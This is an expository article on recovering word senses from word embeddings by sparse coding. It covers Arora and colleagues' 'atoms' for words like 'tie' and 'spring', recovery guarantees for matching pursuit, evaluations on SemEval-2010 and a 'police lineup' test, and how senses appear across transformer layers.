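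The weights are almost always positive, even though k-SVD can give the same atom a positive weight for some words and a negative weight for others. Arora and colleagues suggested that this is because a word's appearances are best explained by the topics under discussion rather than by those that are absent. The positive weights also fit the Linearity Assertion.

They also found that a word's five atoms tend to be quite different from each other, and cited this as evidence that the atoms correspond to different senses. This is weaker evidence, because matching pursuit would choose dissimilar atoms even for a word with only one sense. After it picks an atom, the residual is at right angles to that atom, so adding a similar one would reduce the residual only a little.

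### The atoms for "tie" and "spring"

The easiest way to see what an atom represents is to list the words nearest to it. One atom lies near "instagram", "twitter" and "facebook", and another near "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol". The table shows the five atoms that the algorithm chose for "tie" and for "spring", with an interpretation of each.

| Word | Nearest words to the atom | Likely meaning |
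|---|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt, sleeved, pants | garment |
| tie | season, teams, winning, league, finished, championship | sport |
| tie | scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching, scoreless, replay | drawn match |
| tie | wires, cables, wiring, electrical, wire, cable | fastening |
| tie | operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto, baritone, coloratura | none |
| spring | beginning, until, months, earlier, year, last | season |
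| spring | dampers, brakes, suspension, absorbers, wheels, damper | metal coil |
| spring | flower, flowers, flowering, fragrant, lilies, flowered | season |
| spring | creek, brook, river, fork, piney, elk | water source |
| spring | humid, winters, summers, ppen, warm, temperatures | season |

This result is striking because the algorithm was given no dictionary or sentences. Arora and colleagues noted that the last atom or two are often wrong, and the atom about opera singers clearly has nothing to do with "tie". None of the five atoms for "spring" is as far off, but three concern the season and none concerns jumping. "Tie" also has two atoms for sport. Such repetition can occur because each atom is a topic in which the word occurs, and one sense can occur in several topics.

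The results for "bank" were worse, with only two of its five atoms matching the expected senses. One lies near "hsbc" and "citibank", and the other near "river" and "tributaries". The remaining three lie near "believe", "own" and "why", near "masjid", "chowk" and "bazar", and near "hermetic", "occult" and "freemasonry".

Matching pursuit always selects five atoms, however many senses the word has. Most words in WordNet have only one listed sense, so at least four of their five atoms can't be separate dictionary senses. When Arora's group tested the method, they ignored atoms with small weights. In the July revision, the cut-off ranged from about 0.1 for the most frequent word to 0.3 for the least frequent, because frequent words tend to have more meanings.

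### Broader topics, and a limit of the method

Many of the atoms are closely related. For example, the atoms for jazz, rock, classical and country music are more similar to each other than to any atom for mathematics. Arora and colleagues therefore applied sparse coding to the atoms themselves, representing each as a weighted sum of at most two of 200 new directions. These directions correspond to broader topics. One of them, food, connects the atoms for cooking, desserts, drinks, fruit, vegetables, spices and grilling. The atom for biochemistry is roughly a sum of the directions for biology and chemistry. With only 200 directions in a 300-dimensional space, the second dictionary isn't overcomplete and can only approximate the atoms.

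A word's sparse code doesn't show whether the word has two senses or one sense that belongs to two topics. In the examples above, biochemistry is about both biology and chemistry, whereas "tie" is about clothing or football. These are the AND and OR of the first section, and in both cases sparse coding returns a positive sum of two directions. If the dictionary had no atom for sportswear, "jersey" would look just like an ambiguous word. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence, such as whether words from both topics occur in the same sentences.

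### When recovery is guaranteed

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which matching pursuit is certain to find the right atoms. The best known uses the coherence μ of the dictionary, which is the largest cosine between any two atoms, ignoring its sign. Tropp proved that if a vector is an exact sum of k atoms and

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

then orthogonal matching pursuit finds those atoms and their weights. Any other way of writing the vector then needs more atoms, as *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) points out.

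The reasoning is short. Suppose the largest weight in the sum is 1. The dot product of the vector with that atom is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, because each of the other k − 1 atoms can take away at most μ. The dot product with an atom that isn't in the sum is at most kμ. So the first choice must be one of the right atoms if 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which means that

μ < 1 / (2k − 1)

This is the same condition rearranged. After the first step, the residual is still a sum of the same k atoms, so the argument repeats at the next step. Wang and Shim (2011) based their proof on this observation in *A Simple Proof of the Mutual Incoherence Condition for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*.

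For k = 5, μ has to be below 1/9, or about 0.11. That is possible in principle. According to a formula that Tropp gives, N directions in d dimensions always have

μ ≥ √( (N − d) / (d(N − 1)) )

and for 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions this comes to 0.053. But a dictionary has to be very evenly arranged to get near this limit, and random directions don't come close.

| 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions | μ | Largest k with a guarantee |
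|---|---|---|
| Lowest value the formula allows | 0.053 | 9 |
| Random directions, typical value | 0.28 | 2 |
| Any dictionary with two atoms at a cosine of 0.6 | at least 0.6 | 1 |

Arora and colleagues did not report μ for their atoms, but it must have been well above 1/9. They grouped atoms whose cosine was above 0.6 to avoid giving several example sentences for the same meaning. Grouping them would have been pointless if no atoms were that close. If some were, the last row applies, and the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery even for words with two atoms.

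The theorem's condition also has to cover the worst-case weights. Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen (2014), in *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay*, showed that the condition relaxes towards μ < 1/k if the weights fall off steeply from largest to smallest. They also proved that no guarantee based on coherence alone can allow a higher limit. Words with one dominant sense and several rare ones may have such steeply decreasing weights. For k = 5 the limit would then be 0.2, which is still below the value for random directions.

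The algorithm can still succeed where the guarantee doesn't apply, because the guarantee has to cover every possible combination of atoms, including the most awkward one. *Quantum Sparse Recovery and Quantum Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) notes that the condition can't be improved in general, because there are dictionaries where recovery breaks down as soon as k reaches the limit. The simplest is three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Their coherence is 0.5, which guarantees recovery only for k = 1, and the sum of any two is minus the third. Recovery is more likely for typical combinations, and Aharon and colleagues mention work on probabilistic versions of the theory that gives more realistic assessments.

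Tropp called coherence "a blunt instrument", since one pair of similar atoms determines it for the whole dictionary. His paper also has a sharper test for a single set of atoms, which approximates every other atom as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the atoms that really make up a word. If the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1 for every other atom, matching pursuit will succeed. In the plane example, sportswear is 0.6 clothing plus 0.8 football. These weights add up to 1.4, so this example correctly fails the test. A word whose atoms are far from all the others could pass even if the dictionary has many near-duplicates elsewhere. Running this test on each word's five atoms would be easy, and the results would be more informative than μ.

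Even passing it would be limited evidence, because all these conditions assume that the vector is an exact sum and that the atoms are already known. For inexact sums, Tropp proved under a stricter condition that the error of matching pursuit is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest possible error, or about 5.6 times for k = 5. This limits the size of the error but doesn't show whether the atoms are the right ones. k-SVD also has to learn the atoms from the same vectors they are meant to explain. The evidence that the atoms capture real senses therefore comes from experiments, including comparisons with human judgments.

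### What was new

Researchers in neuroscience and image processing had long used sparse coding, and others had already tried it on words. In 2012 Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell found coherent groups of words with a method called non-negative sparse embedding. In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors to make them more useful for other language tasks. Arora and colleagues credited both papers. They said their new contributions were interpreting the directions as topics in a model of how text arises and using those directions to separate the senses of a word.

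### Building dictionaries for other languages

One of their aims was to build resources like WordNet automatically, because many languages have no good equivalent. They took a word's five atoms, added those of its inflected forms, such as plurals and past tenses, and looked for the Wikipedia sentences that best matched each atom. For "ring", they found sentences about an emerald ring, a ringing phone, a wrestler's ring name, fairy rings of mushrooms, and the rings of abstract algebra, a sense that WordNet lacked. They also suggested showing a person the 20 atoms closest to a word and letting them choose the ones that fit, since people recognise a word's senses more easily than they can list them all from memory.

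Two members of the group and other colleagues extended this work in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (Khodak, Risteski and colleagues, 2017). They found 2,000 atoms too coarse for WordNet's fine distinctions, but adding more didn't solve the problem, because beyond a few thousand the atoms became repetitive. So they kept the atoms and looked for a small cluster of words to represent each pairing of a word with one of its atoms. The cluster starts with the word itself. The program then adds words one at a time, choosing the word that keeps the members as close as possible to each other and to the atom, until there are five. They could separate Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox this way.

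They used the clusters to build WordNets for French and Russian. For each word, a program looked up its English translations and listed all their WordNet meanings as candidates. It then scored each candidate by comparing the word's vector with one built from the candidate's translated synonyms, definitions and examples. The French word "dalle", a flagstone or slab, translates as "flag", so the candidates included flags made of cloth. The cloth and stone meanings both ended up with the same atom, number 892, so the atom alone would not have separated them. But the cluster for the cloth meaning contained the French words for "flame" and "pennant", while the cluster for the stone meaning contained words for paving and tiling.

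Khodak and colleagues used the atoms and clusters to recover correct meanings that had scored too low. They tested the results on 600 words per language, for which native speakers had marked the right candidates. The table gives F0.5 scores in percent. F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision.

| | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to translated synonyms | 60.6 | 54.5 |
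| Adding definitions, examples and related meanings | 66.2 | 64.5 |
| Adding atoms and clusters | 68.4 | 65.2 |

The final French score exceeded the 65.2 scored by an existing French WordNet that relied on many more resources. But most of the improvement came from using the definitions and related information. Sparse coding added about two points in French and less than one in Russian.

### Atoms as topics

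Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues instead used the atoms to identify the topics of 568,262 short reports on violent deaths in the United States. The reports were written for a public health database, and researchers had mostly not studied them because there were too many to read.

They trained 200-dimensional word2vec vectors on the reports and ran k-SVD with k = 5, following Arora's group. To label a passage, their program computes the SIF embedding of a ten-word window, removes the component that all passages share, and picks the atom with the highest cosine similarity to the result. Moving the window through a report gives a sequence of topics. This is close to running the random-walk model backwards, from the words to the topic that produced them.

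They tried dictionaries of 15 to 2,000 atoms and chose 225. Above that size, different atoms quickly began to share the same nearest words, and the fit improved only slowly. The best size evidently depends on the corpus, and a collection of reports on one subject needs far fewer atoms than an encyclopedia. With 225 atoms, sparse coding explained 63 percent of the variation in the word vectors. Five atoms picked the same way from 225 random directions would explain only about a sixth of a random vector, so the sparse structure is real, but more than a third of the variation remains unexplained.

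Many of the topics are easy to recognise. One lies near "unkempt", "messy" and "cluttered", and another near "sparked", "triggered" and "precipitated". Because the atoms are in the same space as the words, the researchers could also measure how close each topic is to words for women or men. These measurements correlated fairly well (0.69) with how often each topic appeared in reports on female and male victims.

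They also ran latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model, which uses the word counts of whole documents. The 25 leading words of a topic had an average pairwise cosine of 0.58 for the atoms and 0.18 for LDA. This comparison favours the atoms, because words near the same direction are bound to have similar vectors. The researchers claimed only that their method finds narrower topics, not that it is better in general.

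They didn't use the weights that connect each word to its atoms, which Arora's group used to separate senses. Their results are good evidence that k-SVD finds coherent topics in a new corpus, but don't show how often a word's atoms match its senses.

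## How recovered senses compare with separately learned ones

To interpret "tie" in a sentence, a program needs a rule for choosing among the word's atoms. Arora and colleagues proposed one and compared its results with those of models that learn a separate vector for each sense. The scores below are for static vectors, and models that compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word have since done much better.

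### Choosing an atom for a sentence

Let w be the word, c the text around it and a one of the word's atoms. The rule gives each atom the probability

p(a | c, w) ∝ p(a | w) × p(a | c) / p(a)

Here p(a | w) is how often the word has that sense, p(a | c) is how well the atom fits the text, and p(a) is how common the atom's topic is in general. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the word and the surrounding text are independent once you know the topic. It divides by p(a) because p(a | w) and p(a | c) both reflect how common the topic is, so multiplying them counts it twice.

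The program estimates p(a | c) as exp(v_a · v_c), where v_a is the atom and v_c is the SIF embedding of the text. It estimates p(a) by averaging these values over random texts. It uses the word's sparse coding weights for p(a | w), because Theorem 2 equates weights with shares of the word's occurrences.

Suppose "tie" has its clothing sense 90 percent of the time and appears in a sentence about a football replay. This figure and the other numbers in the table are invented.

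| Atom | p(a given w) | Fit to the sentence | Average fit to random text | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clothing | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 47% |
| drawn match | 0.1 | 30 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 53% |

The sentence favours the drawn match by ten to one, but the word usually means clothing, by nine to one, so the two meanings are almost equally likely.

This calculation depends on the weights following Theorem 2. If they follow the 2016 rule instead, the sparse code of "tie" has weights of about 1 and 0.52, although the true shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The program would then give the drawn match a probability of 84 percent instead of 53. Since the evidence suggests that rare senses get more than their share of the weight, the program probably overestimates how likely they are.

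Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya (2019) objected in *Word2Sense* that the weights can also be negative or far greater than 1, which makes them hard to interpret. Weights can be large because atoms have length 1 and word vectors are often longer, but this is harmless here because the rule uses only the weights' proportions. Negative weights can't be probabilities, but Arora's group found few of them.

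The program doesn't have to settle on one atom. It represents the word in its context by the average of its atoms, weighted by their probabilities:

u_c = Σ_a p(a | c, w) v_a

In the example, this vector is 0.47 times the clothing atom plus 0.53 times the match atom. The similarity of two uses is the dot product of their vectors. Like AvgSimC, this method compares weighted sums whose weights depend on the sentence. But all words in the vocabulary share the same atoms, so "tie" and "shirt" can get almost the same vector in a text about clothes.

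### Two ways to score a grouping

*SemEval-2010 Task 14* (Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues, 2010) describes the competition that produced the main test of the period. The test covers 50 nouns and 50 verbs in 8,915 passages, mostly from news reports, with an average of 3.79 senses per word. Programs sorted each word's passages into groups, and the organisers compared these groups with sense labels assigned by people.

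One of their scores, the V-measure, combines two properties. A grouping is homogeneous if each group contains only one sense, and complete if each sense is in only one group:

homogeneity h = 1 − H(S | K) / H(S)

completeness c = 1 − H(K | S) / H(K)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

H(S), the entropy of the senses, measures how uncertain you are about a passage's sense. H(S | K) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the passage's group. The other formula swaps senses and groups.

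The paired F-score is computed over pairs of passages instead. Precision is the share of same-group pairs that have the same sense, and recall is the share of same-sense pairs that are in the same group. The F-score combines the two the way V combines h and c.

Suppose there are eight passages with "tie", six about clothing and two about drawn matches.

| Grouping | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|
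| All eight together | 0 | 0.73 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.43 | 0 |
| Six and two, correctly sorted | 1 | 1 |

Putting all eight passages in one group creates 28 pairs, 16 of which share a sense. Precision is therefore 57 percent and recall is 100 percent, even though the program hasn't distinguished any senses. Putting each passage in its own group is just as uninformative, yet it gets a fairly good V-measure because each group contains only one sense.

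The same thing happened in the competition. When Pedersen (2010), in *Duluth-WSI*, assigned passages to groups at random, the V-measure (multiplied by 100) rose from 5.3 with five groups to 23.2 with fifty. The best real entry scored 16.2. On the F-score, no entry beat the 63.5 that comes from putting all of a word's passages in one group. A fair comparison therefore needs both scores, and preferably similar numbers of groups.

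### Results on the 2010 test

Arora and colleagues computed u_c for each passage and grouped these vectors with a version of k-means. The table compares the results with those of three other methods and with random groups.

| Method | Groups per word | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 6.6 on average | 10.60 | 38.05 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | 2.9 on average | 9.00 | 47.26 |
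| Mu and colleagues | up to 2 | 7.30 | 57.14 |
| Mu and colleagues | up to 5 | 14.50 | 44.07 |
| Atoms | 2 | 6.1 | 58.55 |
| Atoms | 4 | 9.9 | 51.85 |
| Atoms | 5 | 11.5 | 46.38 |
| Random | 2 | 2.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 5 | 5.3 | 27.6 |

With five groups, the atoms do better than Huang's model on both scores. They do better than Neelakantan's on both with four groups, but with five their F-score is slightly lower. Compared with Mu's method, they have a lower V-measure and a higher F-score at both settings. (The text of *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* has this the wrong way round for two groups, but its table is clear.)

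The atoms were competitive with separately learned senses, as Arora's group claimed, but a 2010 competition entry called UoY had already beaten the five-group atoms on both measures. It had a V-measure of 15.7 and an F-score of 49.8, although it used 11.5 groups on average. All these methods beat random grouping, but none came close to reproducing the human labels. HyperAI's leaderboard page *Word Sense Induction On Semeval 2010 Wsi 1* lists a V-measure of 40.4 and an F-score of 71.3 for a later system based on BERT, a model that reads each word in context.

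Panigrahi and colleagues also shared senses across the vocabulary, but they used a topic model to learn about 3,000 of them from co-occurrence counts rather than from finished word vectors. With five groups, their method scored 13.7 and 47.34, better than the atoms on both measures. One possible reason is that the counts contain details about rare senses that are lost when each word is reduced to 300 numbers.

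### Representing a passage by a space

Mu and colleagues got their higher V-measure by representing each passage with a three-dimensional space, as in their "typhoon" experiment. The other methods average the vectors of the surrounding words, but these averages may be far apart even when a word has the same sense, as when people launch companies, campaigns and careers. Mu's group expected the spaces for passages with the same sense to have roughly one direction in common, even if the passages otherwise differ.

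The K-Grassmeans algorithm works much like k-means. It starts with K random directions and assigns each passage to the direction closest to the passage's space. It then replaces each direction with the one closest to all the spaces in its group, and repeats both steps. With K = 5, the groups for "Columbia" corresponded to British Columbia, Columbia Records, Columbia University, the District of Columbia and the Columbia River.

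K-Grassmeans deals with one word at a time, so the senses it finds need not be among 2,000 shared topics. Mu and colleagues argued that a shared dictionary inherently limits which senses an algorithm can find. In their example, K-Grassmeans separated three senses of "air" (a live broadcast, the air force and the air that carries a smell). They reported that the other algorithms could not separate them.

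However, the directions themselves make poor sense vectors because they are so similar. Two chosen at random have an average cosine of 0.89, compared with 0.13 for ordinary word vectors. To get usable sense vectors, Mu's group had to label the corpus with the senses they had found and train word2vec again.

They also thought the 2010 test distinguished too many senses. It gives "guarantee" four meanings in sentences where they saw only one, a formal promise. They built another test, with coarser senses, from 50 of the words Arora's group had collected for the police lineup test described below. With up to five groups, their V-measure rose from 14.5 on the 2010 test to 34.4 on the new one, and their F-score rose from 44.07 to 58.17. The new test's passages came from Wikipedia instead of the news, so the coarser senses may not explain the whole improvement. Still, some of the errors on the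 2010 test probably concern distinctions that many readers wouldn't make.

### Similarity in context

The next comparison used the 2,003 pairs of words in sentences that Huang and colleagues collected, and scored each method by its correlation with human ratings. Other researchers got quite different numbers for some of the same methods.

| Method | Score in Arora's comparison | Scores reported elsewhere |
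|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.573 | – |
| Skip-gram | 0.622 | 0.646, 0.652 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | 0.567 | 0.679, 0.693 |
| Mu and colleagues | 0.637 | – |
| Atoms | 0.652 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.657 | – |

Arora and colleagues pointed out that the scores were nearly equal even though Huang's group had retrained vectors on the corpus, while their own senses came from existing word vectors. That is a fair point, but for these tests Arora's group used the vectors predicted from average contexts in their test of Theorem 1, and computing those takes text as well as finished vectors. They did say that common embeddings perform similarly.

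The improvement over skip-gram is less convincing. Neelakantan and colleagues got 0.652 from ordinary 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors, the same score as the atoms. The 0.03 advantage in Arora's comparison is therefore no larger than the difference between the scores of two groups' skip-gram vectors. The comparison also lists a misleadingly low score for Neelakantan's model, close to what the model gets when it uses only the likeliest sense of each word and far below its best result.

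Most of the 2,003 pairs do little to test how methods handle ambiguity. Only 241 of them, or 12 percent, have the same word in two different sentences. The rest compare two different words, many of which have only one sense.

Mu and colleagues noticed that ordinary vectors did fairly well even for ambiguous words, and used the weighted sum to explain why. Suppose you compare "tie" with "shirt". The dot product of their vectors is

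v_tie · v_shirt ≈ α1 (v_tie1 · v_shirt) + α2 (v_tie2 · v_shirt)

The drawn-match sense has little to do with "shirt", so the last term is close to zero. When α1 is close to 1, as it is for the main sense under the 2016 rule, the ordinary vector gives almost the same similarity as the clothing vector would. For a rare sense the similarity is too low, which agrees with Reisinger and Mooney's finding that people preferred a multi-prototype model only for the less common senses.

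### The police lineup

Arora's group also designed a test that both people and programs can take. They chose 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses in WordNet. For each sense, college students picked eight related words from dictionary definitions and examples. The list for the animal sense of "bat" includes "nocturnal", "cave" and "wing", and the list for the sports sense includes "hitting", "ball" and "cricket". The test-taker is given an ambiguous word and 20 such lists, some for that word's senses and the rest for senses of other words, and has to identify the lists that belong to the word.

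Their program first collects the five atoms for the word and five for each of its inflected forms. For each atom a and each candidate list L, it computes

score(a, L) = s(a, L) − s_A(L) + s(w, L) − s_V(L)

Here s(a, L) is the dot product between the atom and the SIF embedding of the list, and s(w, L) is the dot product between the whole word vector and that embedding. s_A(L) and s_V(L) are the list's average similarity to all atoms and to all words. Subtracting them penalises lists of popular words that are similar to almost everything. The program keeps the two best lists for each atom, then returns the highest-scoring lists overall.

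When the program returned four lists, 65 percent of them were correct (precision), and it found 75 percent of the true senses (recall). Choosing four lists at random would give about 18 percent precision and 20 percent recall. The words have 3.5 senses on average, so a program that always returns four lists can't have a precision above 88 percent. Arora and colleagues gave the same test to graduate students in science and engineering, and their program did about as well as the non-native speakers among them, who had seven to ten years of English.

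This good result reflects both the atoms and the whole word vector, which Arora and colleagues added to the score because 2,000 atoms are too coarse to stand for all the senses in WordNet. If a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, it is already close to each of the word's common senses, so the program could use it to find many of the correct lists without any atoms. Running the program without the atom terms would show how much they contribute.

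The lineup is also easier than grouping passages in one respect, because its wrong lists come from randomly chosen words. Most of these lists concern unrelated topics, which atoms distinguish well. The 2010 test, however, includes closely related senses, such as those of "guarantee".

### Do separate vectors help at all?

So far, separately learned senses have been the standard to match. Li and Jurafsky examined whether those senses are useful. The earlier results for labelling parts of speech and judging reviews were part of a larger experiment. The table shows accuracy, except in the two rows on related sentences, which show correlation with human ratings. In the middle column, each occurrence of a word is represented by 50 numbers for the word and 50 for its sense in the sentence.

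| Task | Ordinary, 100 numbers | Word plus sense, 100 numbers | Ordinary, 300 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.882 |
| Relations between two nouns | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| Related sentences, simple network | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| Related sentences, LSTM | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.850 |
| Film reviews, whole sentences | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.774 |
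| Film reviews, phrases | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.854 |

Sense vectors of 100 numbers brought a statistically significant improvement in tagging parts of speech, identifying relations between nouns, and judging how related sentences are with the simple network. Li and Jurafsky suggested that judging the attitude of reviews didn't benefit because it depends heavily on words like "good" and "bad", whose senses mostly express the same attitude. They suggested that recognizing names didn't benefit because a word that isn't a name in one sense usually isn't a name in its other senses.

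Ordinary vectors with 300 numbers did at least as well in every row except the one for the LSTM, a network with gates that control which information it keeps. The difference in that row was not significant. These results fit Li and Jurafsky's suspicion that networks can extract senses from a mixed vector.

For a word with three senses, an ordinary vector of 300 numbers takes more storage than the middle column's system, which needs 200 (50 for the word and 50 for each sense). The longer vector's advantage is that nobody has to identify senses. Li and Jurafsky cautioned that a better method of learning or choosing senses might show larger benefits.

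### Random senses

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018), in *Coming to Your Senses*, questioned whether the gains in similarity scores came from separating senses. They trained skip-gram on OntoNotes, a corpus of 1.5 million words in which people had labelled the senses of many words, and compared ordinary vectors with vectors for the labelled senses. They used AvgSim, which averages similarity over all pairs of senses. They did the same with pseudowords made from random pairs of common words in Wikipedia.

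They then tried sense labels that carry no information. In one experiment, they gave each occurrence of a word a random sense label and trained skip-gram as usual. In another, they ran Li and Jurafsky's program but shuffled the senses it had assigned. Each cell below gives the score for one vector per word, then the score for averaged sense vectors.

| Source of the sense labels | WordSim-353 | Pairs in sentences |
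|---|---|---|
| People | 0.447, 0.413 | 0.640, 0.626 |
| Pseudowords | 0.687, 0.664 | 0.643, 0.552 |
| Li and Jurafsky's program | 0.610, 0.678 | 0.589, 0.662 |
| The same program, shuffled | 0.605, 0.682 | 0.574, 0.662 |
| Random | 0.700, 0.698 | 0.657, 0.673 |

True senses lowered the scores, while shuffled senses raised them as much as the program's own senses did. Purely random labels helped on word pairs presented in sentences, but not on WordSim-353. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that these tests can't show whether a model represents senses well.

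They explained the gains as an effect of sampling. Think of each use of a word as a slightly different vector, and let X and Y be the vectors for random uses of two words. The average similarity of their uses is

E[X · Y] = E[X] · E[Y] + cov(X, Y)

where E means the average and cov measures how much X and Y vary together. A single vector per word estimates only E[X] and E[Y], so it misses the covariance. Dividing the text into batches, computing both words' vectors within each batch and averaging the dot products would recover some of it. On their account, assigning senses divides the text in much the same way, even if the senses are random.

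However, this argument doesn't fit AvgSim, which amounts to the dot product of two averages and so also misses the covariance. A simpler explanation is that averaging several separately trained vectors removes some of the noise from training.

The dot product of averages may also explain why true senses do badly. If a word has two sense vectors at right angles, each of length 1, their average has a length of only 0.71. All the word's similarity scores then fall by 29 percent, while those of a word with one sense don't fall at all, and this distorts the ranking. Random senses of a word have nearly parallel vectors, so their average is hardly any shorter. Dubossarsky and colleagues found that sense vectors were more alike in the models that improved the scores than in their pseudoword models. Their results are therefore evidence against giving true senses equal weight in an average, but they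 don't show that choosing the right sense would be useless.

Nearly equal similarity scores are therefore weak evidence that the atoms and Huang's model capture senses equally well. Neelakantan's model scored 0.653 with one vector per word, 0.672 with AvgSim and 0.693 when the sentence determined the weights. Random labels reproduce the rise to about 0.67, but the further rise to 0.693 probably reflects differences in meaning, because the sentence would not help identify which vector fits if the labels were random.

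The atoms don't benefit from repeated training, since each word has only one trained vector. Their score could still have improved for reasons unrelated to ambiguity, because each atom summarises about 150 words and may smooth out noise in the individual vectors. One could check this by using randomly swapped sentences to choose the atoms. If the score stayed near 0.652, choosing the right sense would not explain the improvement. The 2010 test and the lineup are better evidence that atoms correspond to senses, because both compare a program's answers with senses that people identified.

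The table below compares the two approaches with the alternative of using longer ordinary vectors.

| | Separate sense vectors | Shared atoms | Longer ordinary vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Several vectors for each ambiguous word | One vector and up to five weights per word, plus about 2,000 atoms | One longer vector per word |
| Needed to find the senses | The corpus, and a number of senses or a threshold | Finished word vectors, and a choice of k and m | Nothing, because there is no list of senses |
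| Needed to interpret a sentence | The word's cluster centres | The word's weights, the SIF embedding and how common each atom is | A network trained for the task |
| Main weaknesses | Few examples of rare senses, clusters that aren't senses, no links between words | Close senses with the same atom, irrelevant atoms, weights that may not match frequencies | Rare senses are faint, and senses are hard to inspect |

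## Word senses in models that read context

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that adjust each word's vector based on its context. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed input vector for each one. A series of layers (12 in a small model, 64 in a larger one) then updates these vectors using information from the other tokens. By the last layer, "tie" has one vector in a sentence about a jacket and another in a sentence about a football match.

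### Three vectors for one word

A transformer assigns "tie" a fixed input vector and a different vector for each occurrence. Averaging the occurrence vectors over many sentences gives a third kind of vector. The averaging argument behind Theorem 2 applies very differently to these three kinds of vector.

The average of a model's vectors for "tie" is exactly a weighted sum of the word's sense vectors, because averaging over all sentences with "tie" weights each sense by its share of those sentences. This is true at every layer and would be true of an untrained network, so it is not evidence of how the model represents meaning. Averaging a transformer's vectors to make a static embedding gives exactly the weights of Theorem 2, so rare senses contribute very little to the embedding.

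The weighted-sum argument doesn't apply to a single occurrence of a word, because there is nothing to average. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* notes that a transformer's use of context "need not implement the convex sum" (the weighted average of sense vectors). If the sentence makes the sense clear, a good model should represent mostly that sense.

A mixture of senses would still be reasonable when the sentence leaves the meaning open, as in "I saw a bat", or when two related senses apply at once. Haber and Poesio (2020), in *Word Sense Distance in Human Similarity Judgements and Contextualised Word Embeddings*, give the example "Lunch was delicious but took forever", where lunch is first food and then an event. Homonyms don't allow this, so "The match burned my fingers but ended without a winner" sounds wrong. When people rated from 0 to 100 how similar a word's meaning was in two sentences,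 homonyms averaged 3.76. Words with related senses, such as "newspaper" and "school", averaged 87.12, close to the 92.38 for synonyms. A model that separates the senses of "match" may therefore fail to separate those of "newspaper".

The weighted sum is hardest to establish for the input vector. As in word2vec, each token has one input vector, and every occurrence of "tie" in the training text adjusts it. These adjustments add up, but the result need not be a weighted sum of the vectors that two separate tokens, one for each sense, would have had. Each adjustment depends on the rest of the network, which is also being trained on the ambiguous token. Theorem 2 also relies on one linear map from a word's average context to its vector, and a transformer's layers are not linear. The input vector could even serve as little more than an identification number, with the senses distinguished in later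 layers. Input vectors may still be weighted sums, but the old derivation does not guarantee it.

### Following "left" through the layers

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to BERT's occurrence vectors. They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers and allowed only nonnegative weights. One dictionary is reasonable because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so directions that appear early can persist.

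One of the atoms found by Yun and colleagues responds to the word "left". At layer 0, before the model has used any context, the strongest responses include "left his family" and "left hand". At layer 2 most of them are forms of the verb "leave", and at layer 4 all of them are. Yun and colleagues tested the atom on the Brown corpus, in which people have labelled each word's part of speech. At layer 4, the atom's weight alone distinguished the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score of 0.965. A general part-of-speech tagger scored 0.941, and a version of BERT trained for tagging scored 0.963.

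That comparison favors the atom, because its classifier handled only one word while the taggers have to handle all of them. Telling a verb from an adjective is also easier than telling two nouns apart. Still, the result is good evidence that sparse coding can find a direction for one use of a word after the model has read the context.

The mixing at layer 0 was inevitable because the input vector for "left" is the same in every sentence. The atom for the verb is already active there, as you would expect if the input vector were a sum of sense vectors. However, the layers carry the input vector forward, so the atom may simply contain part of the vector for "left" regardless of its sense. An atom for the direction sense that was also active at layer 0 would make the weighted sum more plausible.

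### Which layer to look at

In larger models too, the separation depends on the layer. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the vectors of ambiguous words in pairs of sentences in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, with 156 to 167 homonym pairs per model. In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and became more similar again towards the end, but the next-word predictions differed most in the last layers. Cosine similarity in the last layers can therefore understate how well a model distinguishes two senses.

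This experiment has two problems. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model's predictions differed clearly, which partly guaranteed the difference they found at the end. The models also read from left to right, so in one of the example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes too late to affect the vector for "bank". That vector can differ from the one in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" only because of the earlier words.

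In general, occurrence vectors differ partly for reasons unrelated to meaning. In a preliminary test of ELMo, an earlier model that reads context, Haber and Poesio found that a word's vector changed significantly with its position, its grammatical role and the length of the sentence. They warned that these effects might overshadow the differences between senses.

### Two objects in one picture

Some image generators, given a prompt with the word "bat", draw both the animal and a baseball bat. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, proposed that the prompt's encoding contains a sum of both meanings and that the generator doesn't have to settle on one. An image can include both objects, whereas a French translation has to use one word for "bat".

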